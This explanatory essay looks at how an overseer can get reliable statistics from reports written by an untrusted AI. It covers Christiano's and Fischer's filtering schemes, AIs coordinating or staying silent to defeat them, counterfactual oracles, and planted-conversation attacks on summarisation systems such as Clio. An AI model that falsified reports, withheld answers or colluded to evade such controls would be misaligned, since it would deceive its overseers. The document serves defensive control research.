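The procedure is slow because it can take two questions per symbol. At ten minutes per question, a proof of 1,000 symbols could take two weeks. Christiano also outlines a shortcut that needs only about 80 questions for a proof of a trillion symbols. It finds the right length by repeatedly halving the range of possible lengths, then adds random conditions that each rule out half of all possible proofs. Adding k conditions reduces N valid proofs to about N/2^k. When only one is left, an AI can safely send the whole proof, because no other message would pass the filter.

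### Why the scheme fails

An AI needs a valid proof to get a "yes", but it can get a "no" by withholding a proof. Christiano relied on the threat of destruction to prevent this, assuming that each AI cares more about its own release than about anything it could achieve by lying.

Commenters, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Vladimir Nesov, objected that the AIs might work together without communicating, by predicting how others in the same position would reason. In the four-symbol example, only one AI has to lie. If the AI that is asked for a proof beginning with 0 supplies nothing, the overseer concludes that the first symbol is 1, and truthful answers to the remaining questions produce 1001. The overseer destroys one AI and then reads the dangerous message.

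Christiano replied that no AI would make that sacrifice, because the others could offer it nothing in return. The commenter cousin_it had already warned that an AI might infer that people run many confined AIs, and might conspire with the others. About two years later, Wei Dai added that each AI might commit to cooperating before it knows whether it will win or lose by doing so.

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* describes a case where such a commitment is attractive. An AI that wants only paperclips controls a universe that can produce 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. If the millionth digit of pi had been even instead of odd, an AI that wants only staples would have controlled a universe that could produce 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before they knew the digit, both AIs would have gained from a deal that whichever one got control would hand it to the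 other. The staple-making AI now asks the paperclip maker to honour that deal. In Christiano's scheme, the AI that has to lie is in the paperclip maker's position. It too would have found the deal attractive before it knew its own part.

Christiano accepted the objection, and *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* now includes a note saying that the scheme "doesn't work at all". The objection doesn't show that real AIs would coordinate in this way. But the scheme was meant to be secure against an AI far more intelligent than its overseer, and Christiano had no proof of what such an AI would do.

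### Demanding a random property

*How to safely use an optimizer* (Fischer, 2024) proposes asking a single AI for a complete answer that also meets a condition satisfied by only a small, random share of answers. If dangerous answers are much rarer than acceptable ones, a suitable condition will probably exclude every dangerous answer and still leave some acceptable ones. The overseer needs a program that can recognise an acceptable answer, though it doesn't have to recognise a dangerous one.

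The condition uses a hash function, which assigns every possible answer a number from 0 to m − 1. The overseer accepts only answers numbered 0. The function is chosen at random from a family in which each answer gets 0 with probability 1/m, and the numbers of any two answers are independent. The AI knows the function, so it can search for an answer that passes.

Let A be the number of acceptable answers and D the number of those that are dangerous. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each dangerous answer passes with probability 1/m, so

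P(some dangerous answer passes) ≤ D/m.

For the other risk, let X be the number of acceptable answers that pass. Its average is μ = A/m. Because any two answers pass independently, their variances add up, and the variance of X is A·(1/m)·(1 − 1/m), which is less than μ. Chebyshev's inequality says that a quantity lands at least a distance t from its average with probability at most its variance divided by t². If no acceptable answer passes, X is 0, which is a distance μ from its average, so

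P(no acceptable answer passes) ≤ variance/μ² < 1/μ = m/A.

Suppose there are 10^12 acceptable answers, of which 10^3 are dangerous, and one answer in 10^7 passes the condition. The chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 10^3/10^7 = 10^−4. The chance that no acceptable answer survives is at most 10^7/10^12 = 10^−5. A stricter condition lowers the first bound and raises the second.

| Share of answers that pass | Chance that a dangerous answer survives, at most | Chance that no acceptable answer survives, at most | Acceptable answers left, on average |
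|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^5 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 10 million |
| 1 in 10^7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10^10 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 | 100 |

The constraint reduces the AI's choice but doesn't eliminate it. In the main example, the AI can still pick any of about 100,000 answers, so its choice falls from 40 bits to about 17. An overseer who would rather have no answer than a dangerous one should use the strictest condition in the table.

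### Silence and common dangers

An AI can weaken Fischer's method by pretending that it has found nothing. The overseer may then be tempted to loosen the condition, but if the looser condition lets one answer in 1,000 pass, the limit on the danger reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything. Drawing a new condition of the same strictness is also risky, because each draw gives the dangerous answers another chance of up to one in 10,000 to pass. The AI could stay silent until one of them does.

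Silence should therefore make the overseer suspicious. If the estimates in the example are right, a capable AI will be left without an answer by bad luck at most once in 100,000 draws. But the overseer can't easily tell whether the AI is hiding an answer, isn't capable enough to find one, or faces a harder problem than expected. Fischer suggests comparing several AIs, but acknowledges that this fails if all sufficiently capable AIs adopt the same strategy of silence. Here the method relies on the same assumption that caused Christiano's to fail.

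The calculation also depends on D, which nobody can count directly. Fischer argues that a plan for taking over the world is extremely hard to devise, so very few acceptable answers will contain one. This is plausible for answers that are dangerous only because somebody optimised them to be, but much less so for ordinary carelessness, such as choosing a database with insecure default settings. If half of all acceptable plans have a flaw like that, about half of the 100,000 survivors will have it too.

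Fischer replies that the random condition removes the hostile selection, and that the overseer should use it only for goals that most acceptable answers would achieve safely. The method therefore suits a mathematical proof better than a plan for curing cancer.

Neither Christiano's procedure nor Fischer's can produce the overseer's percentage, the share of software with a serious flaw. Both work when a problem has many correct answers and a program can recognise them. This percentage has only one correct value, which a random condition would probably exclude. The harmful choice open to the AI is to report a wrong value.

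### Answers that nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke propose alongside their low-bandwidth oracle, works for predictions with a single correct value. The AI can still choose any answer, but the design removes the reward for choosing a manipulative one.

With a small probability, a random event erases the oracle's answer before anyone can read it. If the answer is erased, an automatic system later rewards the oracle for how accurately the answer matched the real outcome. Otherwise, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.

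Let F be the quantity in question, such as a company's profit, and o the oracle's answer. One suitable reward is −(F − o)² when the answer is erased and zero otherwise. The expected reward after an erasure is

−variance of F − (average of F − o)².

The oracle can't affect F through an answer that nobody reads, so the variance and average of F are fixed. Its best answer is the average of F in a world where nobody reads that answer.

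Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published prediction, the profits ran from 25 down to 0. If a prediction was published, the company's profit became 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the oracle predicted 6 for a company that would otherwise have made 6, the company made 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

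The network learned only from erased answers. Its error fell to zero on those but not on published answers, because publication changed the profits. An oracle rewarded for accuracy on published answers would have predicted 10.5 for the same company, which is accurate only because publishing it makes the profit 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked does read it. Heitzig proposes to "take away the choice rather than the influence". Suppose a founder asks how likely a start-up is to succeed, and any of three answers, 10%, 80% or 90%, would become accurate once announced. An oracle that picks one of them is choosing the company's chances of success. Heitzig's oracle instead reports a range set by a fixed mathematical rule, so it has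 nothing to choose. Under certain conditions, the range lies between the probability of success if the oracle gives no answer and the value that repeated announcements would settle on. If those are 40% and 10%, the oracle reports "10% to 40%". The rule still needs honest estimates of how people would react to each possible answer.

This objection matters little for the overseer's main question, which is about flaws that already exist. It would matter for a forecast of how many of those flaws attackers will exploit, because the overseer might respond to the forecast by fixing the flaws.

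### What the counterfactual design assumes

The automatic system has to receive the correct answer even after an erasure. For example, an oracle that predicts whether a medical treatment will work has an incentive to be accurate only if somebody tests the treatment even when nobody has read the prediction. The operators also must not ask a second oracle the erased question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict what happens when people read the second answer, which would bring back the influence that the erasure should remove.

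A reader of *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's post about the work, suggested having the oracle assume that all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that this assumption describes a very unlikely world full of frustrated people, and he preferred to make erasures rarer. If 1% of answers are erased, the chance of three erasures in a row is one in a million.

Another reader doubted that an oracle would care only about the current question. Armstrong answered that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can define it to end with each question. An overseer can't assume that an untrusted model with unknown goals is limited in this way. A third reader raised the coordination problem again. If an oracle believes that similar oracles reason as it does, it may take its own dangerous answer as evidence that an earlier oracle also gave one, and expect that oracle to free it.

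Some later proposals avoid erasing real answers. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasure happens only in the world model the AI uses for planning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests asking a predictor about a world in which people have committed to let a truly random number decide whether they look at its output. It warns that the predicted world should contain no other powerful AI systems, because predictors that simulate one another cause further problems. Both require considerable control over how the AI makes its predictions.

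Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to train a predictor that does not select answers for their effects. It learns from a fixed dataset, and its training never rewards it for what happens after people use its predictions. If several predictions would each come true once announced, separate software chooses among them using written rules that people can audit.

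They bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor by multiplying two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before any training, among those that score equally well on the training objective. The other is the factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and the factor 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. As in Fischer's method, the protection depends on how rare the dangerous cases are. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes or prompt injection. It also doesn't apply to a model trained in the usual way, such as the one that may have written the overseer's reports.

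### Finishing the corpus before drawing the questions

These proposals all concern single answers or predictions, so applying them to statistics of a corpus is an inference. The most useful lesson is that the model should finish all 10,000 reports, and the overseer should store a copy that nobody can alter, before anyone draws the questions or the samples. The draw should use a physical source of chance, such as dice, so that the model can't predict it.

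Suppose the model lies in 1,700 reports to make a true 20% look like 3%, and engineers can test only 20 programs. If the model knows in advance which 20 they will test, it can report those truthfully and lie only about others, so the tests will not reveal the lies. If the engineers draw the 20 at random after the model has finished, the chance of testing at least one falsely reported program is 1 − 0.83^20, or about 98%. Drawing them afterward takes no extra work.

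Choosing questions at random works in a similar way. The model can guess that the overseer will ask for the overall share of flawed software, but not which 20 of 1,000 more detailed questions will come up. If it can falsify the answers to only 50 of the 1,000 without contradicting itself, it will affect one of the 20 on average. If it knew the 20 in advance, it could falsify them all. The overseer has to use the questions drawn, because replacing dull ones would bring back a choice that the model might predict.

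Counting only a random sample of reports also disrupts hidden messages. If 2,000 of the 10,000 answers are yes and the program counts the yes answers in a random 1,000 reports, the count averages 200 with a standard deviation of 12, so chance largely determines its last digit. The drawback is that the overseer's estimate has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points.

A fixed program should compute the figures from the extractor's answers, so that there is only one correct percentage and nobody can pick a more convenient one. This requires the overseer to decide beforehand how to treat invalid answers, how to round, and which version of the extractor to use. The extractor should read each report only once, because a language model can answer differently on different runs, and somebody would then have to choose between the answers. Letting an untrusted AI choose which of 20 accurate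 statistics to show would give it back 4.3 bits, along with the kind of influence that steered the 50 analysts.

The model still controls what the reports say, so if it describes every program as sound, the figure will be 0% however the overseer draws the sample. The filters in Christiano's and Fischer's schemes reject incorrect answers, but a program that counts yes-or-no answers can't. Having a separate copy of the model write each report doesn't solve this, because copies with the same goals could all write the same false report without communicating.

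Bengio and colleagues handle unreliable text by recording most of it as claims, so their predictor learns "the author wrote that X is true" instead of "X is true". An overseer can label figures the same way, as "3% of the reports describe a serious flaw" instead of "3% of the software has a serious flaw".

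## What have systems that summarise AI conversations shown?

Several AI companies run systems that summarise large numbers of conversations. A model reads each one, software combines the results, and an analyst sees only descriptions and totals, much as the overseer would. The companies built these systems to protect their users' privacy, so most of the tests measure how much an analyst could learn about a user. The tests also provide evidence on how accurate the summaries are and how much of the original wording reaches the analyst.

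### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the best-documented of these systems. Anthropic built it to learn how people use its assistant Claude, and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. It works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
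2. Another program converts each free-text answer into numbers that represent its meaning, and groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Software discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few user accounts.
4. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a short title and summary.
5. A model acting as an auditor rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the system removes those rated 1 or 2.

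If Clio grouped the overseer's 10,000 reports by the kind of flaw they describe, with about 100 reports per cluster, the overseer would see the title, summary and size of each of about 100 clusters.

When one model wrote every report, a minimum cluster size that counts accounts removes every cluster, because there is only one author. A minimum that counts reports removes very little of what the model is trying to show the overseer, because the model can write as many similar reports as the minimum requires.

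### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, almost all of it for reading the individual conversations. At that rate, 10,000 reports of similar length would cost about $5.

To measure Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known subjects, in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful subjects, partly because Claude tended to avoid them. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors involved long conversations on several subjects, where the model left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones.

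These figures measure Clio's mistakes on conversations whose authors were not trying to fool it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) cautions that they also cover only questions about a conversation's subject. Nobody had validated the system in the same way on questions that require a judgement about how a model behaved. Deciding whether a flaw is serious also requires judgement, so the 94% may not apply when an overseer asks Clio to do that.

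In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), each use the system to study about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of the conversations, although earlier research had suggested that they mostly kept such tasks for themselves. Researchers can therefore get results from aggregates that contradict their expectations, without reading any conversations.

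The pilot also showed that a badly worded question can easily produce a false result. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, where they could check the answers against the text. Some questions that worked there gave misleading categories on Claude conversations, and nobody could read those conversations to find out why. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had caused misleading descriptions.

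Anthropic warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. The model can also exaggerate, for example by describing legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Sound software could likewise look flawed if the overseer asked for the worst flaw in each report, so the extractor must be able to answer that there is no serious flaw.

Cluster sizes are also unreliable as measurements, because two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is and open-ended clusters for understanding what each category contains. The overseer's yes-or-no count uses fixed categories, but adding open-ended clusters would require the overseer to read free text.

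### Finding misuse

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No conversation broke the rules by itself, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Anthropic also used Clio to look for unexpected misuse before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer.

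Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to check Anthropic's existing safety filters. They compared how often the filters flagged conversations in each cluster with a model's rating of how worrying those conversations were. The filters wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Safety investigations use individual conversations as well as aggregates. For this work, Anthropic turns off Clio's minimum cluster sizes and privacy audit, and can trace results back to accounts. Clio flags suspicious conversations, and a few authorised employees read them to find out what happened before deciding what to do. An overseer who refuses to read the reports needs another way to follow up, such as having engineers test the software in a suspicious cluster.

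Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio can't prove that a harmful pattern is absent. People may disguise what they are doing, and a single extreme case won't form a cluster. If one report in 10,000 described a catastrophic flaw, Clio would probably not show it.

### How the authors' wording gets through

Clio's titles and summaries are free text. A model writes them from the answers of another model, which has read the conversations. Both models are instructed to leave out private information, but no software restricts which words they can use. A phrase, a claim or an instruction in a conversation can therefore pass through both models to the analyst. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that these rich descriptions make formal guarantees such as differential privacy difficult to apply.

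The amount of text the overseer reads also matters. A 300-character description takes up 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character, about 180 times as many as an exact count across 10,000 reports can carry. A hundred such descriptions contain as much text as ten of the original reports.

Some wording from conversations reaches the summaries even when nobody is attacking the system. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the cluster descriptions it planned to publish. They identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained distinctive phrases from the project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster and change how the system writes descriptions.

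*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured copying in a simpler system that describes each cluster by quoting typical conversations. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted recognisable strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of them. At least one planted string appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%), but only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings appeared in a description (2.8%). Any one sentence in the reports would therefore be unlikely to reach an overseer who used such a system, but a sentence that a model repeated in most of its reports would probably appear in nearly every description.

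Mehta then published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used software to delete strings that matched certain patterns. Together, these measures stopped all the leaks but cut the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The patterns included the form of the planted strings, so the result is weak evidence about text that a defender hasn't anticipated. An argument for giving a model wider access, for example, has no standard form that software could search for. The use of quoting also made the test a deliberate worst case, since Clio's models write descriptions in their own words.

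### Planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker can control what a system like Clio writes. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 conversations from WildChat, plus one artificial conversation in which a person discussed an illness. The attacker knew the person's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the illness from the published descriptions.

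The attacker added 49 conversations, just enough to reach the minimum cluster size with the target's. The added conversations resembled the target's and contained instructions for the models that would process them. Annamalai and colleagues repeated this for 100 artificial patients. When the copy ran on Claude models, the attacker named the right illness for 39 of them, compared with 22 for a guess based only on what the attacker already knew. With Qwen models, the attacker was right for 81.

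An attacker who answered only when a description clearly revealed the illness gave fewer answers, but they were far more reliable. With Claude models, this attacker named an illness for 17 of the 100 patients and was right every time.

The attack becomes harder as the number of conversations grows, because the planted conversations are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the success rate with Claude models fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 2% with 100,000.

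The model that audits descriptions gave no protection. In tests by Tamkin and colleagues, Clio's auditor had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 examples, about half of which contained private details that the researchers had inserted. Annamalai and colleagues had several models audit 163 descriptions that revealed a patient's illness. The models flagged none and gave more than half the top score for privacy. Their explanations cited the absence of names and places but didn't account for how age, gender and symptoms together could identify someone. A model that screens descriptions for an overseer could similarly miss manipulation that doesn't look like the examples its designers had in mind.

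In a variation of the attack that is more relevant to manipulation, the planted text made the system describe the cluster as an ordinary request on another subject and include the name of the illness. This worked for 25 of 100 patients with Claude models and 44 with Llama models. The attacker had written less than 5% of the conversations, yet could largely dictate a sentence that the analyst would read. That sentence was harmless to the analyst, and nobody measured whether a different one could change the analyst's mind.

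Anthropic acknowledged the risk when Annamalai and colleagues reported it, but questioned whether a real attacker could carry out the attack. It argues that outsiders don't know a study's questions or dates in advance, and that their conversations would have to be selected in random sampling and pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have those details. They also say the Imperial College audit doesn't rule out the attack.

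Random sampling and secret questions would hardly hinder the untrusted model in the running example, because it wrote every report and can guess the overseer's main question.

### Descriptions built from listed words

In a safer design, the model that writes the descriptions never sees any text based on the records. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind built at Google. The system clusters conversations much as Clio does, but adds random noise to the clustering and to the cluster sizes. A model then reads a sample from each cluster and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords. Another model writes the description from those keywords alone.

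Urania's output is differentially private, so one conversation can have only a limited effect on it. The keyword list also limits what someone who writes many conversations can convey. Ten keywords from a list of 200 carry at most 76 bits, even if their order matters, compared with 2,400 bits for a 300-character free-text description.

This limit depends on where the list comes from. Some versions of Urania build it from the conversations and admit a word only if enough conversations support it. That protects individual users, but a model that wrote the whole corpus could get almost any word onto the list by repeating it across conversations. The overseer should instead use words from an independent source, such as an existing catalogue of software flaws.

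The noise Urania adds greatly reduces how many topics its descriptions cover. Liu and colleagues used the descriptions from a simplified copy of Clio as the standard, and measured what share of their topics also appeared in Urania's.

| Total ε, excluding the cost of building the keyword list | Share of topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 90.7% |
| 16 | 72.3% |
| 13 | 46.1% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 4 | 7.8% |

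Even an ε of 4 is a weak guarantee, because it lets one conversation change the probability of an output by a factor of about 55. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to the noisy clustering, which produced about 3,700 clusters at the weakest privacy setting and 300 at the strongest. An overseer who groups the reports by programming language can skip the clustering.

A language model that compared the descriptions preferred Urania's to the Clio copy's 62% to 70% of the time. But when it scored them separately, both sets averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so the preference is weak evidence that Urania's descriptions are useful.

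Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of possible illnesses. At ε = 25, the attacker's confident answers were right only 48% of the time with Claude models, compared with 100% against Clio. At ε = 50, the confident answers were still always right with Qwen models. The noise protected patients partly by inserting the names of unrelated illnesses into descriptions, which would give an overseer false information.

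### Summaries of fixed totals

In *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation*, Razeghi (2026) replaces clustering with a list of concepts fixed before the system reads any of the records it will summarise. In the main tests, each record can count towards at most three concepts, with a combined weight of no more than one. Software adds up the weights for each concept, adds noise and releases the ten largest totals, which Razeghi calls a semantic plan.

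A language model then writes a summary from the plan alone. A checking program rejects any summary with a concept, number or ranking that the plan doesn't support. This keeps the model from inventing findings, but doesn't check whether the plan matches the records or whether the records are accurate.

Razeghi tested the method on financial complaints, beauty-product reviews and restaurant reviews. Adding noise to all the totals and then picking the ten largest kept most of the weight of the true top ten concepts. The software lost more of that weight at small values of ε when it first chose the concepts with a separate private method.

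At ε = 1, a language model rated the summaries between 4.67 and 5 out of 5 for coverage and for faithfulness, but only between 3.33 and 4 for insight. The model judged each summary against the plan, so these scores don't measure how much information was lost between the records and the plan. One summary of the beauty reviews reported strong support for "easy application", "sensitive skin" and "waste money". A reader can't tell whether the products helped or irritated sensitive skin.

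Summaries of simple keyword counts scored between 3 and 4 for insight, almost as high as the plans. Each method had only three summaries per data set, so small differences mean little. The overseer may therefore lose nothing by reading the table of totals directly.

In another test, Razeghi inserted artificial records that all supported one concept. A few such records seldom got the concept into the plan, but adding more generally raised the chance. An untrusted model that writes every record could therefore put almost any listed concept at the top.

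### What reaches the analyst

OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT conversations is closer to the overseer's design than Clio is. Annamalai and colleagues describe it as using five classifiers that each pick from a fixed list of up to 333 labels. OpenAI publishes only results that combine data from 100 users. Clio can also work this way when its questions are multiple-choice, because it then counts the answers and writes no description of them.

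| System | What the analyst sees | What the records' author can influence |
|---|---|---|
| CanaryBench's quoting system | Extracts from the records | The exact wording |
| Clio, with open-ended questions | Free-text titles and summaries, with cluster sizes | Much of the wording, and the sizes |
| Urania | Descriptions written from listed keywords | Which listed keywords appear |
| Semantic plans | A summary of listed concepts and their noisy totals | Which listed concepts appear, and their totals |
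| Clio with multiple-choice questions, or OpenAI's system | Counts of fixed answers | The counts |

The systems in the last three rows cannot pass on sentences written by a conversation's author, provided that the author did not supply the lists. The author can still make the figures false. Annamalai and colleagues expect that fixed labels would prevent open-ended leaks, but that planted conversations could still help an attacker identify users with rare labels.

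### Records written to mislead the analyst

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these systems against records written to mislead the analyst. Anthropic considers that somebody might plant conversations to make a topic look larger than it is, or to create a cluster that wouldn't otherwise exist. It treats this as a threat to the integrity of research rather than to privacy, judges it impractical for the same reasons as the privacy attack, and reports no experiment.

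The closest evidence comes from *Poisoning the Watchtower*, where planted text in computer logs misled an undefended model 38% of the time when it wrote summaries and 21% of the time when it chose labels. This suggests that limiting a model to fixed answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The model read one log at a time, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect would remain in totals across many logs.

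Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. Clio reached 94% accuracy on 19,476 artificial conversations whose subjects were known in advance. A model could rewrite some of these conversations to disguise their subjects, and researchers could measure how far the accuracy falls. To measure manipulation, they could give analysts either free-text descriptions or counts from the same hostile corpus, ask them to make a decision, and compare how often each group chose what the corpus's author wanted.

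## Which facts can statistics establish?

Even a perfect count shows only how often a claim appears in the reports, not whether it is true. That is enough to answer questions about the text itself. Some other questions concern claims that a machine can check. The overseer can answer the rest only with evidence from outside the corpus, because otherwise the answers depend on trusting the author.

### Facts about the text

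Statistics can establish facts about the text itself, apart from any mistakes by the extractor. Even if the author is dishonest, the overseer can learn how long the reports are and which programming languages they mention.

Disagreement between reports is especially useful because it shows that some of them are false. Suppose the model writes two reports on each program, in separate contexts, and they contradict each other about 8% of the programs. At least one report in each of those pairs is false, so at least 4% of all the reports are false. The overseer learns this without testing any software. Agreement doesn't put an upper limit on the share of false reports, since both reports in a matching pair can be wrong.

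### Claims a machine can check

Some claims come with evidence that software can verify, and mathematical proofs are the clearest case. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, but the people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it the next day. Anyone who relies on their checks learns one reliable bit, that the proof is valid, without reading the text or trusting its author.

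The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four conditions the proof had to meet. The formal statement of the hypothesis had to be right, the code had to compile, the code had to prove exactly that statement, and every step had to be valid.

Only the first condition needed human judgement. The statement is short, and is that every zero of a certain function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. Alpöge didn't write it, since Loeffler and Stoll had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Two independent tools confirmed that the new theorem matched the statement in Mathlib.

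Several programs then checked the steps in an exported copy of the proof, which couldn't run any malicious code hidden in the original. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the copy is 61.6 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 28 minutes and another in just over three.

Checking the statement is often harder than checking the proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a one-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Code can also prove less than a reader assumes. OpenAI published 290 theorems with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and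 OpenAI never claimed that it did.

The checker can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It passed Lean's own checker and a week-old version of an independent one. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program.

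Lean now includes a checker that comes with a proof of its own consistency, and a translation of that checker into another programming language. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the remaining risk is mostly in the software that compiles and runs them, and the same bug is very unlikely to affect both. Breitner, who led the work on the new checker, has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). An overseer who expects a hostile author should still use several checkers written by different people.

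The overseer can apply the same idea to software. A report of a serious flaw can include an input that triggers it, and an automated test can run that input in a sealed environment and record whether the software fails. The overseer must define in advance which failures count as serious and get the software from its maintainer, because the model could supply an altered copy. If 900 of the 10,000 programs fail this way, at least 9% have a serious flaw, whoever wrote the reports.

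This method gives only a minimum for the number of flaws. If an input doesn't reveal a flaw, the software may still have one, and the model can hide a flaw by leaving out the input that would reveal it. Ruling out flaws by machine would take a formal proof about each program and a precise definition of every kind of flaw that matters.

### Why more reports don't help

A report that software has no serious flaw therefore usually rests on the author's word. Even ten thousand such reports may be weak evidence, because errors that share a cause don't cancel out. Large samples are more reliable in opinion polls, for example, where separate respondents make random errors that mostly cancel out.

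Suppose each of n records has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of the average error is then

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For m independent records, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent records the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, 10,000 reports are equivalent to 10,000/5,000.5, or about two, independent reports. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces them to the equivalent of 99. As the number of reports n grows, the equivalent number of independent reports m approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.5, adding a million more reports would still give the equivalent of only about two.

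A correlation this high is realistic when one model wrote everything and the overseer doesn't know how honest it is. Suppose the overseer thinks the model is equally likely to be wrong in 15% of its reports or in 85%. Each report then has a 50% chance of being false. If the overseer learns that one report is false, the chance that another is false rises to about 75%, because the model is now more likely to be one that is wrong 85% of the time. The correlation is 0.49.

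The formula measures only how much the average could vary. If the overseer knows that a model lies but not by how much, the lies also add a bias that collecting more reports doesn't reduce.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

The overseer could ask other models to assess the same software. This helps most if their errors are independent, but researchers have repeatedly found that models tend to make the same mistakes.

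*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more their errors overlapped, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. The overlap was larger in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions in that study, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

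Other researchers have used the formula above to calculate how many independent models a panel is equivalent to. Kohli (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*, 2026) had models choose the better of two responses. The models in *SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online shopping.

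| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Number of independent models it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, each with two prompts (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The last three models were the most accurate on the panels that Hossain and colleagues tested, at 91% to 93%, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they erred independently. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time.

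Software shows a similar pattern. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. They had AI agents write 48 versions and ran each on a million test cases. Two or more versions failed together on 429 of the cases, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of these shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

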